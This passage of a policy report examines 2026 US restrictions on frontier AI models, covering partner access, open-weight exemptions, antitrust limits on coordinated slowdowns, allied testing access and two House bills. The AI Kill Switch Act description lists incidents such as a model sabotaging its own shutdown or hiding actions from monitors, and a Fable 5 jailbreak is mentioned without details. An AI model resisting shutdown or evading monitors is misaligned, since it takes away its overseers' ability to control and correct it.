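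In September, 28 groups from across the political spectrum asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing it only with the largest companies could distort the market and "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) makes the same point. Neither gives an example of a small developer that has lost business this way. There may be none yet, because few small companies have a model near the frontier. But a company planning to build one has to guess how long it will have to wait to sell it.

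The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, which for now gives open-source developers an advantage. They can publish a model the day it is ready, while a closed competitor gives the government up to 30 days of access before release. Their complaint is that they know about the exemption only from people who attended the briefings, and officials could drop it without telling them.

Open-weight developers would also find it much harder to comply if the rules changed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argued that closed developers can more easily meet export controls and licensing rules because they control who uses their models. The June order supports this argument, since no open-weight developer could have obeyed it as Anthropic did.

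Twenty-five companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, asked policymakers not to restrict open-weight models (Rigsby, *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed the request by the end of July. Constantin found this odd because Anthropic had argued a similar case against the June order. Commercial interest could explain both positions, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with free ones.

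### Customers on and off the partner list

Early access lets an approved company repair its systems before its competitors repair theirs. The company can also build products on the new model before competitors have access to it.

The many bugs that Mozilla and Cloudflare found show how large an advantage early access can be, but Anthropic often gave access to direct competitors at the same time. The browser makers Apple, Google and Microsoft were all in Project Glasswing from the start, as were the three largest American cloud companies. Access was less even in banking. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the eleven launch partners, though some of the other organisations with access may have been banks.

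There seem to be no documented cases of a partner winning customers with a product it built during an exclusivity window. Under Google's conditions for Fairwind, only internal security teams get access, which makes this difficult. The customers in the GPT-5.6 preview had a general-purpose model, which is more useful for building products, but they had it to themselves for only 13 days. In that time, a software company could test the model and prepare an updated product for launch day, but probably could not build a new one.

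The advantage is likely to be greater for companies that sell security services, because the limits on cyber functions have no end date. A penetration-testing firm with Mythos 5.2 can test clients' systems more thoroughly than a competitor using the public version. Some partners also compete with the developer. Google and Microsoft could study Anthropic's strongest model for weeks while developing their own models, although Anthropic's terms forbid distilling it into a competing model.

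A longer partner list would reduce the unfairness but increase the risk of a leak. Rotating access among partners works badly for repairs. If three competing banks take turns of 30 days each, the third starts 60 days after the first, and each may still have half its flaws unfixed when its turn ends. By the end, as many employees and contractors have had access as if all three banks had started together, though fewer have had it at any one time.

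It would be better to admit direct competitors at the same time and limit the early version to security work. If more applicants meet the published conditions than the developer can admit, it could choose among them by lottery. Even then, small companies may lack the engineers to use the access, so a fair selection could still mostly help large firms.

Customers can respond by depending less on any one developer. In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Hengesbaugh advises companies to plan for models becoming unavailable and, where feasible, to spread their work across several. He admits that this could be expensive and inefficient. If many companies follow the advice, developers with the second- or third-best model will gain customers. Large companies can afford a backup supplier more easily than small ones.

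### Did customers switch to Chinese models?

OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. In the week of 22–28 June, when Fable 5 was offline, use of the American models on its leaderboard fell by 26% from the week before, to 4.25 trillion tokens, while use of the Chinese models rose by 8%, to 20.39 trillion, according to an article in a Chinese business newspaper (宋, 2026, *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*).

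Most of the apparent fall of 1.51 trillion tokens in American models' usage may come from how the figures count usage, rather than from customers leaving American suppliers. The figures include only models on the leaderboard, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ninth the week before, had dropped off it. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 had handled about 1.27 trillion tokens that previous week without making the list. If the list ranks strictly by volume, Sonnet 4.6 must have handled at least as many, so its exit accounts for at least that much of the apparent fall, even if developers used it almost as much as before.

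The Chinese lead also began before the order. Late June was its ninth week in a row, so it started in the week ending 3 May, nearly six weeks before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The American share of requests had already been falling for a year. Z.ai had also released GLM-5.2 only on 17 June, which is an obvious cause of its growth.

Chinese models kept their lead on OpenRouter after Fable 5 returned. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week ending 22 November, Chinese models on the leaderboard handled 111 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens. That is 53%, up from 44% in late June. By then customers had several new reasons to choose Chinese models, including Kimi K3, so the increase is weak evidence of the suspension's effect.

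Token counts also measure how much work models do, not how much businesses spend on them. Azeem Azhar, founder of the research firm Exponential View, pointed out that simple tasks, such as copying a number from a receipt into a spreadsheet, don't need the most capable models. Businesses can send huge amounts of simple work to a cheap model and still spend most of their budget on an expensive one. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that growing business use of Chinese models had no visible effect on how many businesses pay OpenAI or Anthropic, and suggested that this growth may be overrated. It also found that many businesses are sensitive to price. But Ramp would have expected American developers to cut prices widely if they were losing much business to cheaper models, and they had not.

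The measurements therefore show a long-term move towards cheap Chinese models for some kinds of work, but no clear jump caused by the June order. Linthicum's warning about losing foreign customers is still a prediction. Ramp's data can't test it because they cover only American businesses, and the order was aimed at foreigners.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Limits on access would change competition much less if all the leading developers held back their models together. But an agreement among competitors to hold back models could be illegal, and a lawsuit over a broader slowdown has already raised this issue.

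On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety reasons. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

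The subscribers object to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. They trace the agreement to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, the plaintiffs first have to prove that an agreement existed. Public replies to an essay are weak evidence of one, since each executive could have reached the same view alone, and the Associated Press mentions no agreed date or limit. If there was an agreement, the court would then have to decide how to judge it. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them, but judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against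 the benefits.

Amodei had foreseen this problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The two positions are closer than they sound, because developers can share a test for jailbreaks without much legal risk, while an agreement to postpone their next models is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Miller also thinks, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

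In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether such cooperation needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One suggested that the Justice Department could use business review letters, which tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Another warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out.

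One panellist doubted that safety could ever justify reduced competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in National Society of Professional Engineers. The engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who say that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument, so agency guidance might not protect a joint delay in court.

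Supporters of legal protection want more certainty for the companies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies in May for safe harbours covering AI safety and cybersecurity. A safe harbour is a defined kind of conduct that the agencies agree not to challenge. It could easily cover sharing details of a jailbreak, but would be hard to extend to agreeing on a joint launch date.

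An antitrust exemption has little political support. Senators had at one point secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse, but proposes a structure for safety talks that would not need an exemption.

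### Why a government order is different

The Sherman Act mainly targets agreements between companies. Anthropic made no agreement with its rivals when it obeyed Lutnick's order in June. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 followed a request rather than an order, but it also carried little antitrust risk because OpenAI dealt with officials and not with Anthropic or Google. Competitors are also allowed to lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down, and the subscribers who sued say they do not object to that.

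Companies face more antitrust risk when a scheme is voluntary and involves several competitors. In 1940, in United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil, the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that government officials knew about it and tacitly approved. Developers who used White House meetings to settle launch dates among themselves could face the same problem. There is no public evidence that they have, and each company can follow the 30-day preview without consulting a rival. But the more officials insist that the framework is voluntary, the harder it is for companies to argue that they had to follow it.

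### How common rules could make competition fairer

A cautious developer can currently lose business to a less cautious one, as Anthropic risked doing when it withheld Mythos Preview. Felstead describes the wider danger as a race to the bottom on safety. If every developer with an equally capable model had to meet the same conditions, none would gain by cutting its testing short.

Common rules could also protect a developer from officials who dislike it. If the government had been required to apply one published test in June, it would have had to explain why Fable 5 failed and GPT-5.5 passed, or restrict both. Before raising money to train a model, a newcomer would know the longest its release could be delayed, without needing contacts at the White House.

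The rules would have to spare companies that are far from the frontier, because the cost of a review is a greater burden for a small developer. A threshold based on measured capability would do this better than one based on a company's size or computing budget, which don't reliably indicate whether its models are dangerous. The test could also favor the companies that write it. For example, the large companies drafting the scale for scoring jailbreaks would all benefit from a standard that suits closed models.

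Open-weight developers could accept some common rules. AI Frontiers, which opposes most restrictions on them, would accept independent testing before release if necessary, along with a documented decision to publish. An open-weight developer can meet both conditions, but it could not comply with a rule that requires it to cut off users later.

American rules would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai. A 30-day wait would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at little disadvantage to one another if they all observed it. But it would erase roughly a third of their lead over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka placed about three months behind the best closed models.

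## Allies and users outside the United States

For the first two weeks of the June order, neither Americans nor foreigners could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because Anthropic had switched both models off. On 26 June, officials let some "trusted" US firms have Mythos 5 back, Reuters reported. Foreign organisations had to keep waiting, although the administration had approved many overseas partners earlier in the year.

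### Foreign companies and mixed teams

The order made no exception for allies. Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreign national, whether a British government tester, a Canadian programmer or a Russian intelligence officer.

Companies can usually prepare for export controls, but Anthropic's customers had no chance to prepare for the US restrictions. Fiona Phillips, a partner at the firm Marks & Clerk, says in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that controls on goods such as semiconductors generally set out the restrictions in advance, so businesses can write their contracts and compliance rules around them.

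The rule also divided teams within companies. HSF Kramer points out that a multinational team may have access to a model in the United States but be unable to share it with foreign colleagues, whether in the same office or abroad. This is awkward for any software company and worse for security work, because the person who finds a flaw and the person who maintains the code are often in different countries.

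After Lutnick's letter of 26 June, access to Mythos 5 depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality, because the letter also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees. A French engineer could use the model at a listed American bank but not at an unlisted bank in Paris.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide in July, so it had no nationality restriction to enforce. SC Media UK reports that the model came back with a nationality-verification regime, but this is probably a misunderstanding, since HSF Kramer mentions only the privacy policy that lets Anthropic collect nationality data.

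### How British testers lost early access and got it back

The UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, has the best-documented access of any foreign body. It lists early access to leading models among its advantages, but developers grant this voluntarily and the government doesn't publish a record of it. In January, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, answered a parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. He replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

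The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Jones (2026) says in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this had never happened before. Anthropic said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

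A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

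A senior official gave Politico two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the US wants its own systems secure before partners get the models. The second reason is the defenders-first argument applied to countries. It makes some sense for a programme that gives hundreds of foreign companies a tool for finding flaws, but it is much weaker for the institute, which mainly measures what a model can do and whose results also help American officials. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is consistent with the institute's work on Fable 5 only if US officials had finished their own tests first.

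On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat in cabinet, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep testing models before release. He said he was "very confident" of this, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). By 1 December the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so it was getting more access than an ordinary customer.

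Some members of Parliament want a firmer basis for access. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, and listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. A law granting those powers would have limited effect because, as the committee notes, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a developer under pressure from the US government could delay its British launch instead.

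### Banks and infrastructure operators abroad

Foreign companies have had a less certain path back than the institute. The main changes in foreign access to Mythos-class models were:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | The AI Security Institute tests Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic widens access, including to European organisations |
| 12 June | The order stops all access to Mythos 5 |
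| 26 June | More than 100 approved US organisations get Mythos 5 back, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | The licence requirement ends, but foreign partners wait while Anthropic consults officials |
| September | Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to US organisations |
| October | Britain says its institute will keep early access |
| November | Anthropic takes applications for Mythos 5.2 |

RUSI reports that the European expansion came on 2 June, the same day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The newcomers therefore had at most ten days with the newest models before the order. RUSI also complains that the list of partners is undisclosed, which makes it hard to tell which European banks or power companies joined, let alone which returned.

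In Asia, SK Telecom's case is public because Anthropic removed the company as soon as the White House objected, even though it had passed Anthropic's checks. A foreign operator thus had to satisfy Anthropic and also avoid an objection from officials, who had published no criteria. Ending the licence requirement on 30 June didn't change that. A bank in Frankfurt or Tokyo applying for Mythos 5.2 still can't know in advance whether officials would object.

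### Why American security depends on foreign repairs

Ferren gives the most concrete reason to include allies. American bases in Japan get their power, water and communications from local suppliers, so an attacker can disrupt a base by breaking into a Japanese utility, however thoroughly the United States patches its own systems. He also points to supply chains, which the State Department is trying to secure through an initiative called Pax Silica. An American manufacturer is exposed if an attack halts work at the foreign company that makes its components.

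Shared software is a more mixed argument for giving allies access. A Japanese utility can install American suppliers' patches without access to Mythos, so it needs the model only for software that no American partner will repair, such as its own control systems. Foreign companies whose products Americans use also need the model for their own code. If they can't search it, their American customers stay exposed too.

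In the earlier calculation, partners held 30% of all systems, and a 90-day window reduced average exposure by 17 days. If a third of those systems belonged to foreign partners and the government excluded those partners, the reduction would fall to 11 days. A government that cares only about American systems would see a smaller loss, but it can't set the foreign share at zero, as the Japanese utilities show.

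Ferren's last reason is that the administration wants allies to buy American rather than Chinese AI, and they will hesitate if access can end without warning. He also blames Anthropic for some of the distrust. On 11 June, the day before the order, the company apologised for silently limiting Fable 5's answers to users suspected of trying to copy its technology.

### Leaks and vetting

Every additional partner creates another way for access to leak. In *Locked Down*, Leicht lists what he considers fair questions that security officials will ask developers who want wide access: whether customers will distill the model, whether one of them will find a jailbreak, and whether someone will steal the model from a poorly protected data centre.

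Invented numbers show how quickly the risk adds up. Suppose each American partner has a 0.5% chance of leaking access during an exclusivity window, independently of the others. With 100 partners, the chance of at least one leak is

**1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%**

If each American partner has a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 100 partners and 63% with 200. If the second hundred are foreign and each is twice as likely to leak, the chance rises from 63% to 78%, which is a serious objection to giving access to a long list of foreign companies. But adding a single foreign testing body with a 1% risk to the first hundred partners raises the chance only from 39% to 40%, so the danger of leaks is a poor reason to keep models from the AI Security Institute.

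Foreign partners may well be riskier than domestic ones, because US officials know less about their owners and staff and can't investigate or prosecute them as easily. The risk can also be hard to judge. SK Telecom, for example, has a small presence in China, and its parent group has larger holdings there. An official could reasonably see these ties as a serious risk or a minor one.

Nationality is still a crude measure of the risk, since American companies also rely on contractors like the one reportedly involved in the April leak of Mythos. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting which staff log in and monitoring what they do, as Google does for Fairwind. Giving foreign partners the weights to run on their own machines would be harder to defend.

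### Carney, the G7 and domestic models

Ferren writes that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, about relying on American models. Carney's documented warning came earlier, when he spoke to reporters in Ireland on 14 June, two days after the order, on his way to the G7 summit in France. He blamed nobody for the situation but said that Canada and others would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026; Gillies, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, adds that Carney, a former central banker, compared dependence on a few models to the risks that built up in the financial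 system before 2008.

Canada's prime minister spent 45 minutes discussing AI with French President Emmanuel Macron on the evening of the order, according to an Associated Press story published by The Yeshiva World, *Canada’s PM Warns U.S. AI Restrictions Expose Risks*. He also tied the matter to his existing goal of doubling Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within a decade.

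European politicians were in a similar position. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) says the order confirmed an old European fear and helped the campaign for "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. At the summit on 17 June, Europeans sought checks on American dominance in AI (ABC News (2026), *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*), but got none. At a closed lunch with Trump and other leaders, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding followed (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). RUSI says the leaders did not discuss the order itself.

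Canada's support for the alliance is consistent with Carney's warning. A country can negotiate for better access to American models while it looks for alternatives, and having real alternatives strengthens its bargaining position.

Most of the European alternatives were still plans in June. RUSI lists the European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a strategy for European open-source tools and a proposed law to expand computing capacity. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The June order is unlikely to have prompted either programme, because programmes of this size take a long time to prepare.

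The British government's work extends beyond the institute. Stan reports that Narayan described two trial projects in October in which frontier AI found over a thousand potential weaknesses, and that he set up a task force to protect government systems. These efforts make Britain better at testing and using frontier models, but it still needs someone to supply them.

Some countries outside Europe already have national or regional models, though RUSI presents these as alternatives to frontier models, not equals. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore still depends on Alibaba for future versions, but nobody can switch off a copy it has already downloaded. A government worried about a repeat of 12 June may care more about keeping access than about a few months' difference in capability.

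American companies can also reassure foreign customers through contracts or public promises. RUSI cites Microsoft's earlier pledge to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. Anthropic negotiated in June instead of going to court, and HSF Kramer thinks cooperation may bring quicker results than a lawsuit. Neither approach keeps the model running for foreign customers during the dispute.

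### Can developers show models to other governments before release?

Executive Order 14409 doesn't forbid foreign institutes from testing a model before its public launch. The order provides for the US government to have a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. If a foreign testing institute counts as one of those partners, a developer following this process would give it the model after US officials. The institute would have time to test before the public launch only if the developer left a gap between partner access and the launch.

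The unpublished framework may go further than the order. On 13 October, Conner still listed as an open question whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Narayan had announced the day before that developers may share models with one British institute, but did not say what the framework contains or whether Canadian, Japanese or European officials could expect the same treatment.

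As of late 2026, early sharing with Britain appears to be allowed because the White House stopped objecting to it. In September, a request was enough to interrupt the sharing, without a new law or public notice, and another request could interrupt it again.

The European Union could test this arrangement, because its access doesn't depend entirely on goodwill. RUSI notes that under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and carry out its own evaluations. Developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator. If it demanded access to a model that the White House wanted withheld, the developer would have to choose between a legal duty in Europe and an informal request from the US government, which had already taken two of Anthropic's models offline.

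## Secrecy, favouritism and proposals for a law

In September officials stopped British testers from getting new models early, and in October they relented. They published no rule either time, and they have dealt with American developers in much the same way since June. Critics on the left and right call this a licensing system that Congress never enacted. House members have introduced two bills that would set terms for emergency restrictions.

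### Licensing in all but name

On 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that Executive Order 14409 had created an involuntary approval system under a voluntary name. He had predicted this when Trump signed the order. His main complaint was that nobody could tell a developer what it had to do to get approval. He thought even the administration did not know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. The framework finished in August may have settled this for officials, but in October Conner still listed the question of which models it covers as publicly unanswered.

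*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is by Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank close to the Democratic Party. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that officials now set the standard for a model, control who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. He quotes Sam Altman's announcement that GPT-5.6 would start with a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". He also notes that Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 AI order as a danger to innovation, although it required much less of developers than the current system does.

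Both men have interests in the matter. Ball later joined OpenAI, which gains from faster releases, so his June essay is better evidence of an independent view than anything he has written since. Conner's employer opposes the administration, and much of his argument depends on distrust of this president. But he concedes that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Conner wants more federal regulation of frontier models, while Ball objects mainly to the delay and uncertainty. They would therefore favour different remedies, which gives some weight to their agreement about the problem.

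A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts and penalises it for acting without permission. OpenAI waited for an approval that officials said it did not need, two weeks after a competitor had lost its best models. No developer is publicly known to have refused the preview, so nobody outside the government knows what would happen to one that did. For a developer aware of what happened in June, the arrangement differs little from licensing in practice. An ordinary licence would have some advantages, because the applicant can usually read the criteria, gets a written decision and can appeal against a refusal.

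### The case for the present system

Officials reply that participation is voluntary, and the text of the order supports them. *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the order as a lighter-touch measure than earlier drafts. The firm published it on 11 June, the day before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

Keeping the cyber benchmark classified protects sensitive methods, but this does not justify withholding the whole framework. Officials could publish who makes a decision, how long it may take and where a developer can complain without revealing any test questions.

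A better argument is that AI models improve faster than Congress legislates. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over a hardened network that OpenAI's July model had failed to crack. Congress rarely passes a law in eight months. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who helped write one of the two House bills, admitted in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that Congress "is struggling to keep up".

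This argument is strong against a law that sets detailed technical thresholds, which would soon be out of date, but weaker against a law about procedure. Congress can give officials a standing power to act within hours and set the limits on that power in advance. Officials would then lose no time in an emergency, and developers would already know their rights.

### Favours and punishments

Conner gives hypothetical examples of abuse. Officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. They could hold back one company's model while approving that of a rival, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. They could also secretly demand that a model give or avoid certain answers as a condition of release, which Conner finds easy to imagine because Trump has already issued an order against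 "woke AI".

The party committees are a realistic case. Russian military intelligence broke into the Democratic committee's computers in 2016, so each committee needs the best defensive tools. An official could approve one on ordinary security grounds and leave the other's application pending. Nobody would have to write down a political reason, and the other committee might never learn that its rival had been given access.

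No public evidence shows that officials have chosen or rejected a partner for its politics, or asked for changes to a model's opinions. There is stronger evidence that officials have been hostile to a developer. Since February the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court to label it a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over the terms for using its models on classified systems. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for such work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. The dispute does not show why Lutnick acted in June, but it gave other developers reason to conclude that arguing with the government would harm them.

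Because the rules and the reasons for decisions are secret, neither officials nor the people affected can prove whether the decisions were fair. Several senators have written to the administration to ask for details of the framework.

### Who should hold the strongest models?

Even an honestly chosen partner list gives a few hundred organisations access that everyone else lacks. Conner thinks frontier models may soon be the most valuable economic, security and information tool in the world. A government with sole access to such a tool could use it to watch its opponents or break into their phones. Companies on the list could pull further ahead of those outside it. Independent researchers would also be less able to check official claims about what the models can do, including those used to justify restricting them.

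Supporters of limits answer that open access also gives power to criminals, who are less accountable than the government or a bank. The British reports of autumn 2026 partly support this, since attackers were already using cheap open models and illegally resold accounts. A small company gains little from access to a powerful model if the same release lets an extortion gang attack it before it has fixed anything.

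The amount of power a restriction concentrates depends on what it covers and how long it lasts. Three months of exclusive access to exploit writing gives the holders little beyond a security advantage. Francis's plan would end in permanent control of the best general-purpose models, which would also affect research, business and politics. Because of open-weight releases, the public is currently only about three months behind the best closed models in general ability, so the government cannot get very far ahead of the public just by slowing American launches.

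OpenAI and Anthropic now mostly give the public a guarded version at once and restrict only the advanced cyber functions. This approach therefore addresses much of both worries, but not the state's own use of the unguarded version. Access rules cannot solve that problem. To solve it, courts and legislators must be able to find out what the agencies are doing.

### Two bills in the House

Members introduced both bills on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with five original cosponsors including Trahan. The bill is the core of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found signs of seven weeks of real work in the revision,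 such as shorter deadlines and closed gaps.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer needs no approval to release a model but must publish a report on the risks. The largest developers must also hire a government-licensed assessor. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

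The bill defines catastrophic risk fairly narrowly, as a high enough likelihood that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. "Imminent" means the risk is present or impending.

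The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, he must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order needs a written finding with the supporting facts. He must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom he appoints and may overrule.

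The second bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its main purpose is to make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill also lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to use that ability, but only after a "covered incident". This can be a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct.

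| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA |
| Ground | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Chance to fix the problem first | Yes, unless there is no time | Not required |
| Length | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No limit |
| First appeal | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, with an answer within five days |
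| Court review | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | From the start, if the developer files within 60 days |
| Publication | Final orders, renewals and rescissions | Not required |
| Report to Congress | Within three days | Required, with no deadline |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The AI Kill Switch Act gets a developer to court sooner than the FRONTIER Act does, but otherwise gives the developer less protection. Under the Kill Switch Act, if the Secretary does not answer the petition in time, it counts as refused, and the order can stay in force until he or a court ends it. The FRONTIER Act makes the Secretary justify the order at the hearing and show the developer all the information he relied on. However, the Secretary, who issued the order, or a subordinate he picks as hearing officer is the first to rule on it.

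An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy before selling them. The bill would restrict more releases than the present system does, but every developer above the threshold would know that it had to submit.

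### June 2026 under the proposed rules

If the FRONTIER Act had been law when Andy Jassy told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak, Lutnick would have had to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", identify any correction that would remove it, and state the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic says it got no technical details before the deadline. With those details, it could have started on the right repair that evening.

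Under the bill, Lutnick could also have written a narrower order. It allows restrictions that depend on whether a model has particular safeguards, so he could have suspended Fable 5 until it blocked the technique in Amazon's report. He could still have restricted particular categories of people, including foreigners, but he would have had to connect the restriction to a catastrophic risk.

Whether Lutnick could have issued any order depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked, which the two sides disputed in June. Help with a few minor, known flaws could hardly lead to a billion dollars of damage in one incident, but access to all of Mythos's abilities might. At a hearing, Lutnick would have had to produce his evidence on this point, which the government still has not published.

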